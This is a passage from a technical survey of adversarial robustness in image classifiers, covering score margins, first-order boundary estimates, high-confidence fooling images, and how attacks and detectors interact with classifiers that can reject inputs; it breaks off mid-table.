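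For L-infinity distance, the tester divides the score margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead of by its length. If a gradient of length 2 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that sum is about 111, so a margin of 4 puts the boundary about 0.036 away, or 9/255. With the same margin and a gradient of length 40, the distance is less than half a brightness step.

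The estimated distance to the boundary can be badly wrong when the gradient changes along the way. Like an untargeted attack, the estimate can also miss a closer boundary with another class. If the second-ranked class trails by 4 with a gradient of 2, and the third-ranked class trails by 6 with a gradient of 12, dividing each gap by its gradient gives estimates of 2 and 0.5. A careful tester therefore calculates this ratio for every rival class and keeps the smallest.

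Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires a limit on the steepness everywhere near the image, not only at the image itself. Kalita and Singh (2026) argue in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the prediction changes only if the leading class's score falls or a rival's rises by enough, in total, to cover the margin. If the whole list of scores moves by a straight-line distance $D$, these two movements can cover at most $\sqrt{2}\,D$. With a score margin of 4, the prediction therefore cannot change unless the scores move by at least about 2.83, the distance they move when the leader falls by 2 and the rival rises by 2.

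If a classifier's scores can't move by more than $L$ per unit of L2 change to the image, then a score margin above $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$ guarantees that no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the predicted class. With $L = 2$, for example, a margin of 4 rules out a different prediction for any change smaller than 1.41. For a deep network, however, a value of $L$ that holds for every image is usually hard to calculate or too loose to be useful.

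Kalita and Singh avoid using $L$ by measuring how far the scores move on sample images under six mild operations, such as a slight rotation or JPEG compression. They then set a threshold on the score margin. If new images resemble the samples, the chance that an image above the threshold changes label under one of these operations stays below a chosen level. The bound held in all 84 of their runs. But it covers only the six operations, and an attacker would look for a direction in which the scores move much further.

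### A large margin beside a steep drop

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a large score margin does not limit how fast a classifier's scores change around an image. For any score margin, any positive cross-entropy loss and any rate of change, there is a classifier and an image with a larger margin, a lower loss and scores that change faster nearby.

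The proof constructs a classifier with two classes:

$$f_1 = A - n\,t, \qquad f_2 = 0$$

Here $t$ is the distance moved from the image in one particular direction, $A$ is the first class's lead at the image itself, and $n$ is the steepness. With $A = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the softmax probability is 99.995% and the loss is about 0.00005, but moving 0.01 in that direction removes the whole lead. The lead does not limit the steepness, because $A$ and $n$ are independent in the proof.

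This result shows that the behavior is possible, but not how common it is in trained networks. Steepness alone doesn't make an image fragile. With $A = 10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the scores are just as steep, but the boundary is at a distance of 10.

Asante and colleagues want to show that measurements at a single point, including gradients, can miss instability around it, but their theorem covers only the margin and the loss. In their own example, the gradient at the image has length $n$, so the first-order estimate gives the exact distance to the boundary. An example where the gradient misses the instability needs a flat area before the drop. If the lead stays at 10 until $t = 0.01$ and then falls at a rate of 1,000, the gradient at the image is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, but the boundary is 0.02 away.

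In their experiments, they attacked only 20% of the images in each batch to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and compared ways of choosing those images. One method used the score margin, while their own altered each image slightly at random and measured how much the scores changed relative to the change in the image. On CIFAR-10, their method gave a robust accuracy of 38.5% at 8/255, compared with 31.9% for the score margin and 32.0% for random choice. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.3%, 12.8% and 10.2%. The score margin was therefore no better than random choice on CIFAR-10 and only a little better on CIFAR-100. All these figures come from a 50-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

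### How confident are ordinary classifiers?

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the confidence of three classifiers while developing a way to stop rivals from copying a model through its published probabilities. The margins below are the lead of the top class over the runner-up:

| Dataset | Median top probability | Score margin: 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of images below 1 |
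|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | above 0.99999 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.9996 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |

On a typical CIFAR-10 image, the network assigns less than a millionth of the probability to the nine other classes combined. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on the quality of the network, not the number of classes, because the Tiny-ImageNet model was more confident than the CIFAR-100 model despite having twice as many classes. Three networks are limited evidence for this conclusion, and the Tiny-ImageNet one had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

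A classifier can be this confident and have almost no robustness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained by Asante and colleagues labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, but none correctly under attack at 8/255. The first-order link implies that if a model is both confident and fragile, its scores must change steeply. If an image has a score margin of 14.4 and lies 0.25 from the boundary in L2, that margin must fall at an average rate of about 58 per unit of distance.

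An attack does not necessarily make the classifier less confident. Kalita and Singh compared unaltered images with images attacked by PGD at a budget of 2/255. The unaltered image had the higher softmax confidence in only about 37% of pairs, so low confidence was not a good warning sign of an attack in this test.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks also make high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike any in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, attribute this to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

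A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same units are active, so every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate along the line. The lead of the class whose score grows fastest keeps increasing, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

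The toy classifier behaves like one of these outer regions. Its scores are $1 - x_1$ for A, $x_1$ for B and $x_2 - 1$ for C. If $x_1$ grows twice as fast as $x_2$, the results are:

| Input | A | B | C | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | −9 | 10 | 4 | 99.75% |
| (20, 10) | −19 | 20 | 9 | 99.998% |

The theorem applies to "almost any" direction because the scores of two classes can occasionally grow at exactly the same rate. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the toy example, B's score stays 1 above C's however far the input moves, and B's probability never rises above about 73%. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is a very mild condition for a trained network. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks and those with average or max pooling. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't prevent the effect,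 since moving the input farther away brings the probability close to 1 again.

Some other classifiers don't have this problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network calculates each score from the input's distances to the training examples, and each example's influence fades quickly with distance. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so the softmax probabilities are almost equal. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough:

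$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the nearest training example, $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence fades, and $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. $K$ is the number of classes, and $\epsilon$ is how far the probabilities may depart from equal. With $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 10$ and ten classes, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is more than about 2.2 away.

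The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a real image far from the training data can receive a probability near 1.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) created images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps a new image whenever it gets the highest confidence score so far for any class.

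On a network trained on MNIST, evolving each pixel separately took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static but received at least 99.99% confidence as each digit. The same method did much worse on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99%. A second method, which evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

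The patterned images often contained a feature of the object the network labelled them as. For example, an image labelled a baseball had red stitching on a white background. Where an element was repeated, removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the networks rely on local features more than on an object's overall shape. Some images also received 99.99% confidence from a second network with different starting weights or a different design.

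They then added the images to the training data as an extra "fooling" class. The retrained MNIST networks learned to recognise the old images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

Hein and colleagues instead made half of each training batch noise images, for which the network had to spread its confidence evenly over the classes. The network still made confident predictions on images close to the noise images, so in a stronger version they used PGD to find the most confident prediction within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 of each noise image, and trained the network to be uncertain there. This version greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs while keeping about the same accuracy on the original task.

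Unlike most adversarial examples, these images are not close to a real photograph, but they help explain why a maximum-confidence attack can succeed so well. After an attack crosses the decision boundary, the wrong class's lead can keep growing as long as the scores stay close to linear, even if the image looks nothing like that class.

### When score margins rank images correctly

The score margin doesn't need to equal the input margin to be useful. If images with larger score margins always lie further from the boundary, a tester can find the most fragile images by sorting. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* calls a model with this property margin-consistent. For any images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

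$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the score margin. A model is margin-consistent exactly when, for every budget, some threshold on the score margin separates the images an attacker can change within the budget from those the attacker can't. If even one pair is in the wrong order, a budget that falls between their input margins makes such a threshold impossible.

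The test covered 32 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, most from RobustBench. For each model, a minimum-distance attack called Fast Adaptive Boundary estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images. A check on these estimates compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 to AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

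Kendall's rank correlation then measured how well the two margins agreed. It takes every pair of images and subtracts the share that the two margins put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. A correlation of 0.75 means that they agree on 87.5% of pairs, if there are no ties. The last column below shows the practical cost of imperfect agreement. It gives the share of robust images that a score-margin threshold wrongly flags when it is low enough to spare as many as possible but still catches 95% of the vulnerable ones at 8/255:

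| Models | Correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 model XU80 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 model DI0 | 0.28 | 83% |

Both exceptions come from training methods designed to increase the input margin directly. One is the method of Xu and colleagues, and this result lends some support to their warning about the two margins. Two models are too few to show that the training goal caused the mismatch. Low robustness didn't cause it, because XU80 had one of the highest robust accuracies in the group, at 63.9%, while a CIFAR-100 model with 19.0% had a correlation of 0.83.

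Limiting how steeply the scores can change doesn't guarantee that score margins rank images in the same order as input margins. For example, if the score margin can never exceed the input margin, one image might have an input margin of 1 and a score margin of 0.9, while another has an input margin of 2 and a score margin of 0.5. Both obey the limit, but the image with the larger input margin has the smaller score margin.

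*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* suggests that margin consistency appears when the network stretches distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every image. In the first-order link, the gradients would then have similar sizes, so dividing the score margins by them would barely change the order of the images. The measurements fit this explanation. The input margin correlated with the distance in deep features between an image and its adversarial version, and this feature distance correlated with the score margin. Correcting for the small differences in spacing between the class weight vectors changed the correlation by only 0.04 at most. Melis and colleagues also measured the distance in deep features for the iCub.

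For the two exceptions, the features still contained distance information that was missing from the scores. A small extra network, trained on the features of 5,000 images with known input margins, predicted a better ranking. It raised DI0's correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 and XU80's from 0.43 to 0.62.

On a margin-consistent model, a tester can estimate robust accuracy by attacking 500 random images, finding the score-margin threshold that best matches the results, and applying it to the other 9,500. The estimates were accurate for the margin-consistent models but not for the two exceptions. The tester still needs a sound attack to find out whether a model is margin-consistent, and results from the sample are only reliable for similar images.

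A threshold on the score margin also offers little protection against someone who attacks the margin itself, because a maximum-confidence attack may push the image over the threshold. A threshold would have flagged nearly all the adversarial images used in the study, but those images came from a minimum-distance attack, which is expected to produce small margins. On one model, 99% of them had margins below 0.04, while the threshold was 8.35.

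### Slack, shortfall and drift

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the first-order link to judge whether an attack with few steps will give a misleading result. The "budget" is the number of attack steps, and the size of the permitted change stays fixed.

For each correctly classified image, they multiply the size of the gradient by the perturbation budget. This gives the largest drop in the score margin that the gradient alone predicts. They use this predicted drop as the unit for three measures:

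- *Slack* is the original score margin.
- *Shortfall* is how far the actual drop from a single full-sized step against the gradient falls below the prediction.
- *Drift* is the extra drop that PGD finds beyond that single step.

Slack has a simple meaning. It equals the first-order estimate of the input margin divided by the perturbation budget, so a slack of 2 puts the estimated boundary at twice the permitted distance. After the attack, the remaining margin in the same units is

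$$\text{slack} + \text{shortfall} - 1 - \text{drift}$$

The attack fails if this value is above zero. The 1 is the predicted drop, the shortfall term adds back the part of that drop that the single step did not achieve, and the drift term subtracts any further drop found with PGD.

Take an image with a score margin of 4 and a gradient of size 8, under an L2 budget of 0.25. The predicted drop is 2, so the slack is 2.0. Suppose the shortfall is 0.3:

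| | Drift 0.9 | Drift 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score margin | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Drop from the single step | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Extra drop from PGD | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Remaining score margin | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Slack + shortfall − 1 − drift | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The image passes the test with a drift of 0.9 but fails within a distance of 0.25 with a drift of 1.5, even though the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary was 0.5.

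The experiment covered 42 encoders, which are pretrained networks that convert images into features. Huang and colleagues left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features to recognize 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the same 994 images. They compared 10 steps of PGD with 200 steps, using five starting points for each of two step sizes. The longer attack increased computing time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

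For the encoder ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps and 8.4% survived 200. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost 2.0 percentage points over the same interval. Across encoders, the survival rate after 10 steps did not predict the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). The median drift after 10 steps was a much better predictor (+0.811).

This makes sense if drift is a sign of curved scores. When the search finds much more in ten steps than in one straight step, it will often find even more with further steps. In a subset of 20 encoders, drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of +0.884 with the increase in drift between 10 and 200 steps. Slack had a correlation of only −0.020 with that increase, so the first-order estimate of distance did not predict which encoders it would fail for.

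The comparison with survival rates slightly favors drift, because an encoder that has lost nearly all its images after 10 steps can't lose many more. The survival rate therefore can't have a simple relationship with the later loss. Counting only the images that survived the short attack avoids this limit and gives a correlation of +0.669 for drift. The result also held for 11 encoders excluded from the main analysis (+0.882) and for L-infinity attacks (+0.819). When related encoders were grouped, the 95% confidence interval for the main result ran from +0.423 to +0.945, so the relationship is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain.

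A tester without time to run a long attack on every model could use drift to choose which ones to examine. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points between the two attacks. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among those 17. Only 5 of the 11 with the highest survival rates were, barely more than the 4.5 expected from a random choice.

Two images that look equally safe after a short attack can differ in how likely they are to fail under a longer one, and shortfall explains why. For example, two images with a slack of 1.4 both end with a remaining margin of 0.4 if one has no shortfall or drift and the other has 0.9 of each. In the second case, the straight step did badly and PGD made up for it by taking a different route, so a longer search is more likely to find a better one. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues extended the attack to 500 steps for images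 that had survived 200. None of the 478 images with low shortfall and low drift failed, but 79 of the 283 with high values of both did.

The same measures can show how a defence works. Penalising curved scores during training reduced the Swin-B encoder's drift by 1.015, but it also reduced slack by 0.601, and survival after 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points. Training that reduced drift while protecting slack raised survival by 25.7 points. Four encoders already designed to be robust differed from ordinary versions mainly in having 4 to 39 units more slack. None of the four lost any images between 10 and 200 steps.

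The small perturbation budget almost guaranteed that last result. Huang and colleagues chose budgets small enough that some images withstood the attack on ordinary encoders, and their L-infinity budget was 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the 4/255 used for ImageNet on RobustBench. Rounding to whole brightness steps would erase such a change if the original image had whole-number pixel values. Drift is therefore promising as a warning that takes little compute for ordinary encoders, but it may not predict the collapse of robust ones at the larger budgets where they start to fail.

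## Testing classifiers that can reject an image

Some classifiers can reject an image instead of naming a class for it. To cause an error in such a classifier, an attacker must make a wrong class score highest and also get the image past the rejection rule. Many rules reject an image when the classifier's confidence is low, so the attacker must make the classifier give the wrong class high confidence.

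Take a classifier with two scores, $A = 1 - x_1$ and $B = x_1$, that rejects any image whose leading class leads by less than 0.8. An attacker starts from an image with $x_1 = 0$ and raises the first pixel:

| $x_1$ | Leading class | Lead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | A |
| 0.2 | A | 0.6 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | Tie | 0 | Rejected |
| 0.7 | B | 0.4 | Rejected |
| 0.9 | B | 0.8 | B |

A minimum-distance attack stops at a change of 0.5, where the classifier rejects the image. A tester who used only this attack would report no accepted errors at any budget, even though a maximum-confidence attack finds one at a change of 0.9.

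The rule gives some protection, since the attacker needs a change of 0.9 instead of 0.5. But it also rejects every unaltered image with $x_1$ between 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering needs a change of just over 0.1.

Real classifiers show the same effect. The minimum-distance examples in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* had such small score margins that almost any rejection threshold would appear effective against them.

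### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

A blind-spot example lies far from all the training data, in a region where the classifier's scores have little to do with real images. An indistinguishable example has deep features that match those of another class, even if it still looks like the original image to a person.

Suppose a network describes each image by a single deep feature, $z$. Training images of class A have values near 0, and those of class B have values near 4. A linear classifier gives B a lead of $z - 2$ over A, and rejects an image if neither class leads by at least 1. An RBF classifier, whose scores fall with distance from the training data, gives A a score of $e^{-z^2}$ and B a score of $e^{-(z-4)^2}$. It rejects an image if neither score is above 0.5.

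| $z$ of the altered image | B's lead (linear) | B's score (RBF) | Linear output | RBF output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, just past the boundary | 0.1 | 0.03 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 10, a blind spot | 8 | almost 0 | B | Rejected |
| 3.8, indistinguishable from B | 1.8 | 0.96 | B | B |

The RBF classifier's distance-based rule rejects the blind-spot example, which the linear classifier accepts with the largest lead in the table. Neither classifier rejects the indistinguishable example, because some real B images have the same feature value.

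The two classifiers also respond differently to a maximum-confidence attack. The linear classifier's lead grows without limit as $z$ increases, so the attack moves the image further into the blind spot. The RBF classifier's score for B peaks at $z = 4$, so the same attack moves the features toward those of real B images. Distance-based rejection therefore can't stop an attacker whose budget is large enough to move the features to another class.

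An experiment in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) fits this account. It tested two detectors that look for unusual features in a network's hidden layers. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from a class average relative to their normal spread. The other uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), based on distances to neighbouring examples. Both detectors had to accept 99% of the correctly classified unaltered images.

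When the attack on CIFAR-10 started from random noise, the LID detector accepted 0.1% of the resulting images and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 2.4%. When the attack altered real photographs by up to 0.03 per pixel value, the error rate on accepted images was 99.0% with LID and 94.1% with Mahalanobis. Distance-based detectors would fail in this way if the features of the altered photographs matched another class, but Stutz and colleagues didn't check whether they matched.

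### Detectors at different levels of confidence

The highest-confidence adversarial examples are not always the hardest to detect. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network, setting the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 0 for low confidence and 50 for high confidence. For mixed confidence, they set $\kappa$ to a random odd number from 1 to 29 for each image.

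Their own detector, ML-LOO, blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the network's output changes. On adversarial images these changes tend to be more widely spread. Because this difference weakens when the wrong class has a large lead, the detector also measures the spread for units in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues compared it with three older detectors, using 1,000 mixed-confidence adversarial images and their originals as training data. The table shows the share of new adversarial images that each one caught while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered images:

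| Detector | Low confidence | Mixed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | 22% | 28% | 60% |
| LID | 11% | 19% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis | 16% | 21% | 93% |
| ML-LOO | 34% | 59% | 97% |

All four caught the high-confidence images most often, probably because $\kappa = 50$ produces images unlike those the network normally receives. A lead of 50 is far larger than most score margins Ullah and Khojasteh measured on unaltered images, though they used a different CIFAR-10 network. Yang and colleagues chose the mixed range so that the network would be about as confident on adversarial images as on ordinary ones, and the older detectors did badly on those adversarial images.

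The training images matter too. In a separate test, the LID detector was trained on ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples and caught 99% of new ones. After training on mixed-confidence images, it caught 11% of the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence images were apparently the same kind as the ordinary examples, since the kernel density detector had identical scores in both tests. A detector's result may therefore reflect how closely the test images resemble its training images more than how well it detects adversarial images in general.

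All these attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could do better, so even the low figures may be too favourable.

Other detectors do fail on high-confidence adversarial examples. Feature squeezing simplifies an image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. This works when the image is barely past the decision boundary, because a small change to the image is enough to change the prediction. But when the wrong class scores far above the others, the prediction can stay the same, and the detector misses the adversarial example.

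*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) first classifies the image normally, then again with some of the network's weights randomly removed. It removes more weights when the first answer is more confident. If the two sets of probabilities differ a lot, it flags the image as adversarial. In unclear cases it repeats the test up to a set limit, and it accepts the image if the results are still unclear.

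They tested both methods on two ImageNet classifiers, using the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. These are the results for the harder to detect of two kinds of target class:

| Classifier | $\kappa$ | Average L2 change | Caught by feature squeezing | Caught by DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10 | 1.69 | 84% | 91% |
| VGG16 | 70 | 7.43 | 6% | 84% |
| ResNet50 | 30 | 1.63 | 89% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 140 | 9.22 | 48% | 89% |

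On VGG16, DNNShield and feature squeezing each wrongly flagged 6% of unaltered images, so the comparison is fair. On ResNet50, DNNShield wrongly flagged 6% and feature squeezing 3%. Testing only at $\kappa = 10$ on VGG16 would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

An attacker should use a large lead against feature squeezing, but a smaller lead worked better against the detectors in Yang and colleagues' test. A tester can't know in advance which case applies, so they should try a range of $\kappa$ values.

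Samavatian and colleagues also built an attack against DNNShield. It makes the network's probabilities for the adversarial image resemble those for a real image of another class, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much this resemblance matters. At $\beta = 0.01$, the attack fooled both classifiers every time, and DNNShield caught 95% of the images on VGG16 and 84% on ResNet50. At $\beta = 0.1$, DNNShield caught 81% on VGG16 and 39% on ResNet50.

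The 39% detection rate is low, but at that setting the attack fooled ResNet50 on only 31% of images. If the detection rate covers only those images, about 19% of all attempts got past both the classifier and the detector, compared with 16% at $\beta = 0.01$. The average L2 change was also more than five times larger, and the alterations were clearly visible.

Because DNNShield makes random choices, an attack on it should average the gradient over many random runs. Samavatian and colleagues tried a version of this, but it did not converge on a successful adversarial image. They treat this as evidence that the defence works. It could equally mean that the search was too weak, and they don't report the checks that would show which explanation is right.

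### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right class for every image within the budget. The network isn't trained on images just outside the budget, and may be equally confident in a wrong class there. Stutz and colleagues instead train the network to become less confident as the change to the image grows, hoping that its confidence will stay low beyond the budget. The classifier then rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

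Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their normal labels. For the other half, PGD searches for the change within an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1 - \lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{10}$$

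Here $y$ is the correct label, written as a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 100% for an unaltered image, 41% when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and about 10%, which is close to guessing, when it uses half or more.

This target avoids a conflict that adversarial training can create. Suppose one image makes up 70% of the data and another, with a different label, makes up the remaining 30%. The two are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, so each is a permitted alteration of the other. Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to predict both labels confidently at both points, so its lowest possible error is 30%, from misclassifying the rarer image. The new method requires only uncertainty about the altered images, so the network can still classify both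 originals correctly.

Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold $\tau$ using unaltered images alone. They choose the value at which the network accepts 99% of the held-out images that it classifies correctly. They then measure the *confidence-thresholded robust error*:

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{images with a permitted version that is accepted and misclassified}}{\text{images with a permitted version that is accepted}}$$

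The permitted versions of an image are the original and every altered copy within the budget. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, the classifier rejects every version of four, and it accepts and misclassifies at least one version of 24 of the other 96. The robust error is 24/96, or 25%. Rejecting an altered copy avoids an error, but the test image stays in the denominator if the classifier accepts any other version of it, such as the original.

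For each distance measure, they combined several attacks, most of which maximised the probability of a wrong class, and kept the most confident error for each image. These are the errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the same rejection rule for both networks:

| Permitted change | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 |
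| L-infinity 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 10 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

The new method was slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used in training, but much better against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which neither network was trained on. It also accepted none of the images that started from random noise, while ordinary adversarial training accepted 75%.

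But the reported L2 error of 52.2% must be too low. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and changing every one by 0.03 gives an L2 change of about 1.66. An L2 budget of 2 therefore permits every change that the L-infinity budget of 0.03 permits. The error under the L2 budget should be at least about 61%, even after allowing for a possible difference in the denominators. The L2 attacks must have missed errors that the L-infinity attacks found.

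The results for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size, have the same problem. The reported error is 39.1% for L-infinity attacks and 29.0% for L2 attacks. Against L2 attacks, the calibrated network still looks better than a network with ordinary adversarial training, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Stutz and colleagues' own comparison of attacks on SVHN points to the same conclusion. For the ordinary adversarially trained network, the best single attack run gave a robust error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all 84 runs together. For the calibrated network, the best run gave 23.6% and all the runs together gave 39.1%. They take this larger gap as evidence that their network is harder to attack. It also means that the search had not converged and more runs might have found more errors.

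They did improve the search in other ways. Their version of PGD takes a step only if it raises the wrong class's probability, and otherwise shortens the step. It also makes one attempt from the unaltered image, which proved an effective starting point. It still needed up to 1,000 steps against the calibrated network, compared with 200 against a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

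A later test of the method was less demanding. In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) trained a confidence-calibrated network on MNIST digits and attacked it with standard PGD from the Foolbox library. With rejection switched on, they found no accepted errors at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, whereas Stutz and colleagues had found a robust error of 7.4% at the same budget.

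The two networks were not identical, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But an attack that doesn't aim for confidence in a wrong class is a poor test of this defence. Standard PGD usually lowers the true class's probability, and the network has learned to spread its probability evenly across the classes for such images, which leads to rejection.

### Deep Neural Rejection

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) uses distance-based rejection at several layers of a network. The method extends a simpler rule, based only on the last layer, that members of the same group had used for the iCub. Even a small change to the pixels can give an image the features of another class by the last layer, but earlier layers may still contain signs that something is wrong.

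The defence works on a network that is already trained:

1. Choose three layers and take the image's features from each.
2. Give each set of features to its own support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores every class.
3. Combine all these scores in a further support vector machine of the same type.
4. Reject the image if the highest final score is not above a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise, predict the class with that score.

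It does not need adversarial examples for training, unlike the confidence-calibrated method or the detectors in Yang and colleagues' test.

For the evaluation, Sotgiu and colleagues designed a maximum-confidence attack that takes the rejection rule into account. They treat rejection as an extra class with a constant score of $\theta$, and use PGD to minimise

$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y,\ j \neq 0} s_j(x')$$

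where $s_y$ is the true class's score and class 0 is rejection. An attack that accepted any change of output might stop as soon as the defence rejected the image. Leaving out class 0 means that only a real wrong class counts as progress. They also tried ten successively doubled step sizes to avoid getting stuck.

The formula doesn't quite match the attacker's goal, because it never checks whether the wrong class scores above $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 and the attacker can reach two images:

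| | True class | Wrong class | Wrong class's lead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Rejected |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Wrong class |

The attack selects the first image, which the defence rejects. A better objective to maximise would be $\max_{j} s_j - \max(s_y, \theta)$, where $j$ ranges over the wrong classes. This is positive exactly when the defence accepts a wrong answer, and it is −0.1 for the first image and 0.1 for the second. With RBF scores, a large lead usually requires features close to the wrong class, so the original formula may work well in most cases, but it could have missed some accepted errors.

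Sotgiu and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget and 1,000 test images in each of five runs. They set the threshold so that the defence rejected 10% of unaltered images. As the budget grew, the rejection rate rose at first, because the altered images had features far from those of any class. At larger budgets, the defence could no longer detect the altered images, whose features had become indistinguishable from those of training images.

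Deep Neural Rejection was only slightly more accurate under attack than the last-layer rule, though both beat the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer rule rejected more images at budgets from 0.1 to 1. Deep Neural Rejection was still more accurate because it classified more of the remaining images correctly, so comparing rejection rates alone would have favoured the less accurate method.

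The accuracy curves for this test also need careful reading, because Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error when the image is unaltered but as correct when the attacker may alter it. If a classifier rejects 100 of 1,000 unaltered images and gets 880 of the rest right, its accuracy is 88% at a budget of zero but 98% at a budget too small to change any output. They also report the rejection rate, which lets readers separate this effect from real robustness.

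### Scoring a classifier that can reject

An attack succeeds when the classifier misclassifies an image instead of rejecting it, so the main result should be the share of images for which the attacker can cause this within the budget. On that measure alone, a classifier that rejects every image would get a perfect score. Fentham and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the shares of images classified correctly, rejected and classified incorrectly.

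They needed all three because their method tries to correct errors as well as reject images. Sixteen small networks each decide whether the image belongs to a particular group of classes. Each class has a pattern of 16 yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in at least eight places. The method can therefore correct up to three wrong answers without ambiguity, and it rejects the image if no class's pattern is close enough to the networks' answers.

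The table shows their results for MNIST digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The attacker made the images on a separate network and transferred them:

| Classifier | Correct | Rejected | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
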